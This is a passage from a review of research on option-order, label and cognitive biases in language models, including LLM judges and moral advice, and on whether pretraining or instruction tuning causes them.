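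PriDe can estimate the prior from 5% of the questions and apply it to the rest. On ARC, a set of science questions, this reduced the average imbalance by 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3. But on MMLU, the imbalance of Llama 2 70B rose from 4.1 to 5.7. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, as one would expect if the prior matters most when the model has the least information about the answer.

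PriDe's success doesn't show whether models favour an option's letter or its position, because A always comes first and the estimated prior combines the two. The same is true of later variants. *SCOPE* (2025) estimates the preference from prompts with no meaningful content, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds up scores over rotated options to correct a strong bias in its small tuned models.

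### First tokens and written answers

For open models, Zheng and colleagues used the probability of each option letter being the next token. As in the forecasting test by Guo and colleagues, these probabilities can be misleading when a tuned model is more likely to begin its reply with something else, such as "Sure!".

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of answer in *Look at the Text*, using four tuned models told to reply with a single letter. They also shuffled the options and used entropy to measure how much the chosen content varied. An entropy of 0 means the model always chose the same content, and 2 means it spread its choices evenly over four options.

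| Model | Written answer differs from first token | Variation, first token | Variation, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The written answers were less sensitive to option order than the first-token answers, except in Mistral, which usually started its answer with the option letter. They were also more accurate. Gemma scored 50.8% on MMLU with written answers and 30.2% with first-token answers. The written answers from Gemma and Llama 2 7B had less option-selection bias than first-token answers corrected with PriDe. Reading the second or third token instead of the first, to skip a model's usual opening words, helped only a little.

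A considerable part of the bias reported for tuned models therefore comes from how researchers read the models' answers. But the written answers still changed when the options were in a different order, so better measurement removes only part of the bias.

### What tuning changes

The measurement problem affects comparisons between base and tuned models. Zheng and colleagues found that the imbalance on MMLU fell from 23.0 in the base version of Llama 2 7B to 13.5 in the chat version, but rose from 7.5 to 14.3 in the 13B model and from 4.1 to 12.8 in the 70B model. These figures all use first-token probabilities, which Wang and colleagues found misleading for the 13B chat model in about a third of cases. When the answer options had no letters, the 13B chat model's imbalance was only 2.9, compared with 9.6 for its base version, so it would be premature to conclude that tuning made the 13B model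 more biased.

There is better evidence that the tuning data matter. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and 13B on multiple-choice questions. They then moved all the correct answers to one letter at a time and averaged the change in accuracy. After training on MMLU, the average change was 7.7 points for the 7B model and 3.8 for the 13B. After training on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options, the averages were 1.3 and 2.8 points. The 13B model also favoured B after training on MMLU, but chose B less than the other letters after training on CommonsenseQA.

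Xue and colleagues point out that the correct answers are spread almost evenly over the option letters in the CommonsenseQA training data, but not in MMLU. The comparison is only suggestive, because they tested each model on the same kind of question it had trained on, and the two sets also differ in difficulty and number of options.

They attribute the bias to weak symbol binding, meaning that the model can identify the right content but fails to connect it to its letter. As evidence, they show that when changes in training made a model choose the same content more consistently across all possible orders, its bias also tended to fall. This is almost true by definition, since a model with a strong letter preference can't consistently choose the same content when that content moves to a different letter.

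A small amount of tuning can also reduce a letter preference. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) tuned two models on practice questions for the American bar exam. Before tuning, Llama 2 7B chose C too often, and Llama 3 8B, already instruction-tuned, chose both C and D too often. After tuning on 75 to 125 examples from each of seven areas of law, Llama 2's choices were close to balanced and Llama 3's preference for D had shrunk. A model could balance its choices just by learning to spread its answers, but average accuracy also rose, from 18.5% to about 36% for Llama 2. Part of that gain came from better formatting, because 43% of Llama 2's responses before tuning were malformed.

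### Labels in two-player games

*Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (Herr, Acero and colleagues, 2024) studied choices labelled A and B in two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating pays best if both players do it, but hunting alone is safer. The prompts gave only the points for each combination of A and B. The researchers varied which action each label stood for, whether each player cared about personal or common gain, and the order of the labels. Sometimes listing B first separates the effect of a label from the effect of its position.

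When it answered without reasoning first, the base version of Llama-3-8B mainly followed the order of the labels. The instruction-tuned version was influenced equally by the order and the stated preferences, and the biases were weaker overall. The right move partly depends on those preferences, but in the main tests, where Llama-3-8B responded to them as the tuned version did, they mainly changed which label bias it showed. It practically always chose A when told to put its own gain first, and whichever label came first when told to put the common gain first, with almost no difference based on what A and B meant.

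Tuning had therefore made the model respond to more of the prompt without making it reason about the points. Models also differed in which position they favoured. GPT-3.5 tended to choose the first label and GPT-4o the second.

### Option-selection bias in newer models

In October 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the answer-moving test on models up to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. The table shows the gap in points between the best and worst place for the correct answer, when the models answered directly, with and without five worked examples in the prompt:

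| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. This is true when comparing the largest and smallest models, but the gap does not shrink steadily with size. The examples made some models much worse, possibly because the correct answers in them were unevenly spread over the letters. Language also affected the gap, which was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese when GPT-5.2 reasoned step by step. The test keeps the letters in alphabetical order, so it can't separate a preference for a letter from a preference for its position.

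When the models reasoned step by step without examples, the gap in English shrank for most of them and was about 5 points or less for every model. However, DeepSeek-V3.2's gap rose from 1.6 to 3.4 points, and GPT-5.2's did not change. With five examples, reasoning raised GPT-5.2's gap from 2.2 to 8.1 points. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found that reasoning increased or reversed position bias in four small models choosing between economic options.

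The bias also appears when models write the questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models place the correct answer unevenly across the option positions, and that the skew is stronger in some larger models. Models trained on such questions could learn the same skew if developers don't shuffle the options.

### Order effects in models used as judges

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. To check whether the order of the answers affects the result, they show the model the same pair in both orders. If it picks whichever answer comes first both times, it is choosing by position.

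In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. They kept the summaries about the same length because the models favoured longer ones. When the models had to choose a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed from 24% of verdicts (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1), compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

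The favoured position depended on the layout of the prompt. When the article came after the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1's order-driven verdicts went to the second summary 3.6 times as often as to the first. When the article came before the summaries, they went to the first 52 times as often as to the second. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. The first summary was always A and the second always B, so a fixed preference for a letter or for the start or end of the list can't explain the reversal.

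Other results also suggest that whether a model favours the first or second answer depends on the task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the second answer in 273 of 329 comparisons affected by order, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first on 21 of 29 questions. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that order effects are strongest when the two answers are close in quality. Zarei and colleagues similarly interpret order as something a judge falls back on when it has little other basis for choosing. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that even a judge that scores one answer at a time can be swayed by the order in which the scoring guide lists the possible scores.

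Training can change a judge model's preference for answers in a certain position. The judge in *Writing-Zero* (2025) favoured the second answer after fine-tuning, but moved towards an even split during reinforcement learning. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that one existing reward model scored 75.8 or 29.6 on the same test, depending on the order of the answers. The paper's own judge, trained with the order randomised, remained stable.

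### Architecture, data or measurement

Architecture is a poor explanation for label preferences, because the causal mask does not distinguish the token "A" from the token "D". It could contribute to position preferences. But if it determined them, deeper networks should favour the start of the list more, as Wu and colleagues' theory predicts, and the Llama families show no such regular pattern. Falcon 40B also did best before instruction tuning when the correct answer was at C, and afterwards when it was at D, although its architecture had not changed.

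The direction of the bias more likely comes from training data, especially the data used in tuning. The cleanest test would tune copies of one base model on the same questions and change only the position of the correct answers, as Yu and colleagues did for retrievers. It should measure bias from the models' written answers wherever possible, because first-token probabilities can make a tuned model look much more biased than it is.

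## Biases in models before and after instruction tuning

The most direct way to find out what tuning contributes is to test the same model before and after tuning. Two studies from 2023 did something like this, and their results seem to conflict. In one, tuned models had biases that their base models lacked. In the other, the human-like errors of earlier models almost disappeared in ChatGPT.

### The decoy, certainty and belief effects

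In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak and colleagues compared GPT-3, T5 and Mistral with their tuned versions. Besides belief bias and the certainty effect, they tested the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior third option changes people's choice between the other two. Suppose one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, while another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. A third phone with a rating of 60 and a price of $438 is a decoy, because it costs more than the second phone but is rated no higher. Adding it makes people more likely to choose the second phone, which looks like good value by comparison.

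The researchers generated hundreds of questions for each test and listed the options in every possible order. In some decoy questions the decoy favoured the more expensive product, and in others the cheaper one. The table gives the bias scores of each base model followed by those of its tuned versions, which for GPT-3 are davinci-002 and davinci-003:

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments | Decoy favours expensive product | Decoy favours cheaper product |
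|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| davinci-002 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

The certainty effect and belief bias were stronger after tuning in all three families, although the rise in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. The decoy results were mixed, with Flan-T5 responding to decoys that favoured the cheaper product and Mistral-Instruct to those that favoured the expensive one. Itzhak and colleagues concluded that tuning either introduces biases or amplifies existing ones.

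They also suggested that preference tuning adds to the effect, because they classed davinci-002 as only instruction-tuned and davinci-003 as also preference-tuned. OpenAI never published the full details of either model, so the rise from 0.24 to 0.67 could have other causes.

### What a score of zero means in a base model

The decoy scores suggest that the original GPT-3 was not weighing the options at all. The control questions have two options and the treatment questions have three. A model that always picks the last one will choose the favoured product in half of the control questions and a third of the treatment questions, for a score of

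1/3 − 1/2 = −0.17

GPT-3, which almost always picked the last option in these questions, scored −0.15 and −0.17. In the certainty test, both versions have two options, so always picking the last one would produce a score of exactly zero. GPT-3's score of 0.00 is therefore weak evidence that it had no certainty effect for tuning to strengthen.

Mistral's base model, by contrast, was probably responding to the content of the options, since its decoy scores of 0.03 and −0.05 are well above the −0.17 expected from guessing. But it showed a certainty effect only when the prompt included examples, which is the likely case of surfacing described earlier.

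On syllogisms, the base models may have shown almost no belief bias because they were guessing. When comparing the likelihoods of their answers, Itzhak and colleagues corrected for how probable each answer was after the word "Answer:" alone. This reduces the effect of a model's preference for a particular answer, but doesn't correct for a failure to follow the argument. Among the GPT-3 models, belief bias rose with accuracy, as one would expect if poor reasoning had hidden the bias in the base model. The scoring method probably matters less, because applying the same correction to tuned models gave similar results in a small trial.

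The score for valid arguments can also be positive without any belief bias. It is the model's accuracy when the conclusion is believable minus its accuracy when the argument consists of made-up words, so a tuned model that handles ordinary words better than made-up ones would get a positive score. Part of Flan-T5's score of 0.50 could come from this.

Some base models, such as Chinchilla, show belief bias, so the bias can arise without instruction tuning. The 2023 paper did not settle whether the biases begin in pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues favoured that explanation in their 2025 study.

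In the 2023 scores, observed bias was usually higher after tuning. Gupta and colleagues found a sharper contrast with misleading cues. In four of their five base models, these cues changed answers only 0.2% to 4% as often as in the tuned versions.

### Errors that disappeared in ChatGPT

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave trick questions to 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. The study used 150 new puzzles modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the solver must work out when the cave was half full. The correct answer is 59 days, though 30 is tempting.

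Another 50 questions were "semantic illusions", which contain a false assumption. One asks which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. The church is in Barcelona, so a model that answers "Antoni Gaudí" has missed the error. The researchers counted that answer as an intuitive mistake only if the model could say where the church was when asked separately.

| | Puzzles: correct | Puzzles: intuitive error | Illusions: correct |
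|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% |
| davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% |

People's score on the illusions comes from the study's preprint, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022).

The smallest models rarely made the intuitive error, because they mostly misunderstood the questions and gave other wrong answers. The davinci models made it in 70% to 90% of their puzzle answers, and ChatGPT almost never did. A human-like mistake can therefore be a sign of partial competence, because a model has to understand a puzzle to make the intuitive error.

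ChatGPT usually wrote out its working, while davinci-003 did not. But when the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer, ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly, and ChatGPT-4's fell by only 7 percentage points, to 88%. Davinci-003 still did poorly when it wrote out its working. Telling it to use algebra cut its intuitive errors from 80% to 29%, but it got only 28% of the puzzles right because it made more mistakes of other kinds.

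ChatGPT may also have trained on similar puzzles. Two solved examples of one type raised davinci-003's accuracy on that type from 2% to 92%. That type is easy to learn because the correct answer just repeats a duration from the question. Hagendorff and colleagues consider training on similar examples a less likely explanation for the semantic illusions, which are much more varied.

### How both results can hold

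The two studies agree about davinci-003, the only model that clearly appears in both. It had the strongest certainty effect in *Instructed to Bias* and made the intuitive error in 80% of the puzzles. It had also already been tuned. Hagendorff and colleagues note that OpenAI had used preference tuning since davinci-002 and made ChatGPT-3.5 by tuning davinci-003 further for chat. The drop in errors therefore occurred between an earlier and a later stage of tuning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* also treats the two findings as complementary.

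The puzzles also differ from the gambles in having correct answers that a model can calculate. A choice between two gambles depends partly on taste, so better mathematics need not change it. GPT-4 still scored 0.20 for the certainty effect, 0.41 for belief bias on invalid arguments and 0.38 for decoys that favoured the expensive product. Whether a test has a correct answer doesn't explain all the results, however. GPT-4's certainty effect was less than half the size of davinci-003's under the same conditions, but its belief bias on invalid arguments, which do have a correct answer, was only slightly smaller.

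The tests also differ in whether the model could work through the problem in its answer. ChatGPT was free to explain its answers to the puzzles, while Itzhak and colleagues told Mistral-Instruct to give only its choice.

Belief bias, like the puzzle errors, has since largely disappeared in some of the strongest models. On the syllogisms used by Poddar and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 100% accurate when the logically correct answer matched prior belief and 98.6% accurate when it did not. Tuning does not guarantee this, since Llama 3.3 70B Instruct scored 85.3% and 53.6%.

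### Inaction and "no" in moral advice

Even when a moral dilemma has no agreed answer, a model's advice should not depend on how the question is phrased. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the tuned version of Llama 3.1. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, even when acting would lead to the same outcome or a better one (omission bias). They also had a bias towards answering "no", which people did not.

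The models showed the omission bias when asked whether to help others. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, such as quitting a job, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were.

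The researchers measured the lean towards "no" by rewriting dilemmas from a Reddit forum so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. A model with this lean might say "no" both when asked whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate and when asked whether to stay in the meeting. The gap between the two phrasings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the models.

The evidence that tuning is responsible comes from three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version had both biases, while the base model and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, had neither. Including Centaur makes this a better test than comparing only the base model and the chatbot, because Centaur's tuning also taught it to answer questions about choices. If any tuning that made Llama answer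 properly brought out the biases, Centaur should have had them too.

Cheung and colleagues have some evidence that chatbot tuning causes the bias. But it comes from one model family, and it can't show whether the example answers, the preference judgments or something else in the tuning was responsible. Centaur was trained on human choices, which might have removed a bias towards "no" that other tuning would have brought out.

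More recent work shows how much omission bias varies between tuned models. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, the first version asks whether you will have your friend put down a badly injured deer, and the second asks whether you will stop your friend, who is about to do it. A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer suffer in the first case and die in the second, so its answers agree only in favouring inaction.

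| Model family | Smaller model: "no" to both | Larger model: "no" to both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B, 27B) | 55.0% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 49.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B, 27B) | 27.4% | 16.5% |

A model that answered at random would say "no" to both in 25% of cases and "yes" to both in another 25%, but these models said "yes" to both in less than 9% of cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the opposite tendency, with "no" to both in 6.3% of cases and "yes" to both in 22.7%. Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas that divided a panel of simulated philosophers, which raised the rates. On a random sample of their dilemmas, the average over all eight models was 17% instead of 30%.

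The test includes no base models, and it can't separate omission bias from a tendency to answer "no", because inaction is always the "no" answer.

### Splitting the yes-no bias into its parts

The lean towards "no" is ambiguous because a model that answers "no" may be rejecting the proposal, favouring the word, or choosing whichever option the prompt lists last. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could affect models' moral choices.

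Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Ratings on numerical scales first gave each model's stance, its view of the dilemma itself. Huang then asked whether the model approved of an action and whether it opposed it, so that "yes" supported the action in one question and rejected it in the other. The difference in support between the two is the apparent yes-no bias, d. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means a lean towards "no". Measuring it with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first gives two parts:

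position = (d with "yes" first − d with "no" first) / 2

word = (d with "yes" first + d with "no" first) / 2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d was −0.91 with "yes" first. The reported parts are −0.21 for position, a bias towards the last option, and −0.70 for the word. These imply that d was −0.49 with "no" first.

The part of the bias attributed to the word "no" could still reflect a reluctance to affirm anything, however the answer is worded. Huang therefore replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied their meaning and order. This isolates any preference for the affirmative or negative verdict itself. For Sonnet 4.5, that preference was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero, so the model's bias was toward the word "no" and the last position rather than toward rejecting proposals.

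GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost the reverse pattern. Its apparent bias in the ordinary test was only −0.08, but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. A preference for the word "no" may have cancelled this out in the ordinary test. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one measurable bias, though each estimate is based on at most 18 dilemmas.

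The biases mattered most when a model's stance was close to neutral. When Huang let models state a decision in their own words, a second model identified a clear choice in 97.5% of cases, and these choices mostly matched the stance from the ratings. As with multiple-choice questions, part of the bias comes from the answer format.

These results make it harder to attribute the bias to tuning. Llama's chatbot version could have learned to favour the word "no", a position in the list or the negative verdict, and the comparison by Cheung and colleagues doesn't show which. The bias also changes between releases from the same developer, as Claude Sonnet 5 favoured "yes", unlike Sonnet 4.5. A general tendency of human text to favour "no" would not predict that reversal. Differences in tuning could explain it, but Huang tested no base models, and the two releases may also differ in their pretraining.

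## Swapping the tuning data to separate pretraining from tuning

Comparing base and tuned models can't show whether the tuning data introduced a bias or only brought out one that was already latent. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak and colleagues tried to find out which by swapping the instruction data of two models. Models tuned on the same data should have similar biases if the biases come from that data, but each model should keep its usual biases after the swap if they were latent in the base model.

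### OLMo, T5 and the exchange of data

The experiment needed two base models with public instruction data and clearly different biases after tuning. OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and T5-11B met both conditions. *Instructed to Bias* had found that T5's certainty effect and belief bias rose with tuning. OLMo's certainty effect instead fell from 0.00 to −0.13, and its belief bias on valid arguments fell from 0.04 to −0.32.

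OLMo's usual instruction dataset is Tulu-2, which consists of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's is Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks as single questions and answers. Itzhak and colleagues tuned each base model on each dataset with three random seeds, for a total of 12 models. They then measured 32 biases, 30 of them from the tests by Malberg and colleagues. The table gives averages over the three seeds for four of the biases:

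| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect and belief bias depended mainly on the base model. All six OLMo models had a negative score for belief bias, and all six T5 models had a positive one. The certainty effect tended to depend on the base model too, but the scores from individual seeds overlapped. Loss aversion, which means giving losses more weight than equal gains, depended on the instruction data instead. Its score was positive in all six models tuned on Tulu-2 and close to zero or negative in all six tuned on Flan.

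To save computation, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. With this lighter tuning, the results may understate the influence of the data. The original Flan-T5, which Google tuned in full, scored 0.44 for the framing effect and 0.50 for belief bias on valid arguments, far above the 0.11 and 0.10 in the table. The original tuned OLMo scored 0.35 for framing, so the large gap between the two base models on that bias does not appear in the fully tuned versions.

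### How much depends on the random seed

The random seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of the added weights. Changing only the seed moved some scores considerably. The three OLMo models tuned on Tulu-2 scored 0.66, 0.32 and 0.60 for the framing effect. For status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, they scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Their accuracy on the MMLU exam questions stayed between 45% and 46%, so equally capable models can differ in their biases by chance.

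Averaging over seeds removes some of this noise. The averaged scores correlated with those of the original tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. These correlations leave most of the variation between biases unexplained, though Itzhak and colleagues call them strong.

The experiment did not vary the pretraining seed, which can also affect bias scores. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten Pythia models that differed only in their pretraining seed. On a test of social stereotypes, the models' overall scores differed by up to 4 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19 points. OLMo and T5 each come from a single pretraining run, so some of the difference between them could be due to chance.

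### What the silhouette scores mean

To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in a space with 32 dimensions. They then checked whether the points lay closer together for models with the same base model or for models with the same instruction data. Their main measure was the silhouette score. For each model, a is the average distance to the other models in its group, and b is the average distance to the models in the other group:

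silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

The average over all models lies between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.18 | 1.33 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 | 0.028 |
| Random assignment | 1.25 | 1.27 | 0.014 |

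Grouping the models by base model gave a significantly higher score than shuffled groups, but grouping them by instruction data did not. When the comparison used a separate score for each of 6,000 test scenarios, both groupings were significant, with values of 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for instruction data. An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups without information about their training placed all but two with others that shared their base model.

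These results support the claim that the base model shaped the pattern of biases more than the instruction data did. But 0.104 is a low score. Models with different base models were only about 12% farther apart than models that shared one, so the groups overlap heavily. The score also doesn't mean that pretraining causes 10% of a bias, or that it matters four times as much as tuning. The ranking depends on the choice of models and data, and could reverse for two similar base models tuned on two very different datasets.

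### A shared pattern can still depend on tuning

The clustering compares patterns across biases, not how much tuning raises them. An invented example with two base models, two datasets and two biases shows the difference:

| Model | Anchoring | Framing |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A, before tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A, tuned on either dataset | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Base model B, before tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 |
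| B, tuned on either dataset | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The four tuned models have a silhouette score of 1 when grouped by base model and −0.5 when grouped by tuning data, so the base model determines which bias appears. But neither base model shows any bias before tuning, so tuning determines whether one appears.

The real results could be similar. They are compatible with *Instructed to Bias*, where tuning usually raised the scores, because a bias can grow with any instruction tuning and still follow a pattern set in pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues interpret their results as latent biases that tuning brings out or modifies. The base models' scores can't confirm this. They were close to zero on the biases that OLMo and T5 had been chosen for, but the two models may have been guessing on the bias tests, since they scored only 28.6% and 23.0% on MMLU, where guessing gets about 25%.

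Both datasets also contain only instructions with example answers, not preference data, so the experiment can't show how much preference tuning contributes.

### Separating the parts of pretraining

OLMo and T5 differ in more than their pretraining text. OLMo was trained to predict the next token with a causal mask, whereas T5 was trained to fill in missing stretches of text and processes the prompt in both directions. "Pretraining" in this experiment therefore combines three of the four possible sources of bias: the text, the objective and the architecture.

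A smaller comparison partly avoids this problem. Itzhak and colleagues took six models that other groups had already tuned in full, three based on Llama 2 7B and three on Mistral 7B. The tuning data for each was either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The silhouette was 0.096 when they grouped the models by base model, 0.014 by instruction data and −0.001 at random. Llama 2 and Mistral both predict the next token with a causal mask, so neither of those features can explain the difference between them. However, there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even the best grouping would turn up by chance one time in ten, which is too often to count as significant.

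Changing only the pretraining text is a more direct test. Yahia and colleagues did this for social stereotypes, using 25 one-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and objective. They measured how often a model gave a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a matching sentence that contradicted the stereotype. On one test, a model trained on the Dolma 1.7 text collection did so in 61.0% of cases, and a model trained on another collection, DCLM-Baseline, did so in 61.9%. A model trained on a mixture of the two reached 63.5%.

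The pretraining text may still matter despite such similar results, since large text collections may all contain much the same stereotypes. In two other models, OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, the preference for a stereotyped sentence was stronger when its key words appeared together more often in the pretraining text. This correlation was absent before training and consistently present from step 2,000 onwards, as one would expect if the models learned the stereotypes from the text.

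Yahia and colleagues also found that OLMo 2's overall stereotype scores rose mostly in the first 7% of pretraining and stayed fairly stable through instruction tuning, preference tuning and reasoning training. But their measure may understate the effect of tuning, because it ranks sentences by probability, and Bondielli and colleagues found that tuning hardly changes such rankings.

### Reward models built on Llama and Gemma

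Base models can also influence preference tuning. A reward model usually starts as a language model, and anything it inherits from that model could affect the scores used to tune other models.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten public reward models based on Llama or Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 questions, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the questions asked for the worst thing. The paper compared the scores for words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", with the scores for words about communion, such as "love" and "friendship".

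When asked for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. On average, a Gemma model's ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama model's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

These public models had not all trained on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own, starting from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and using identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference judgments from a dataset called Skywork, the gap between the two was widest at the start of training. It narrowed over roughly the first third and then stayed about the same. They also trained on different amounts of a second dataset, Unified Feedback, and compared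 the results with two other sets of reward models:

| Reward models compared | Preference judgments | Difference after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma, Unified Feedback | 13,000 to 53,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma, Skywork | 77,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma, Unified Feedback | 106,000 | Much reduced |
| Llama and Qwen, Unified Feedback | 106,000 | Remained |
| Public Llama and Gemma models | More than 630,000 | Still large |

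The public models in the last row were trained with an extra term that preserves the language model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its values. More data therefore seems to help, but no single amount is enough for every pair of models and every training method.

The swap alone does not show that the difference comes from pretraining, because the reward models started from language models that Meta and Google had already tuned. Christian and colleagues therefore also examined the base versions. Among 82 nouns, base Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than base Gemma did.

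To search the whole vocabulary for differences between two language models, they used this score:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p and q are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give to a word. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.05 and Llama gives it 0.40, the score is 0.225 × 2.08 = 0.47. The first factor keeps scores close to zero for words that neither model would use, since their probabilities can differ by a factor of a thousand without affecting any answer. Among the roughly 85,500 tokens shared by the two instruction-tuned models, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes.

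A preference for "freedom" over "love" is a value rather than a reasoning bias, and one-word answers reveal little about how a model handles a real request. But the experiment shows that two reward models trained on the same preference data can still have different leanings.

### Geopolitical leanings that appear after tuning

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about where geopolitical leanings come from. It compared the base and tuned versions of seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models were given short scenarios about conflicts between two countries, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft in its airspace. They had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. The tests covered 28 pairs of countries in English, French and Chinese.

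The researchers measured each preference in log-odds. Zero is neutral, and a score of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of a country. These are the scores for China in the four Chinese models, with English prompts:

| Model | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | 2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | 0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

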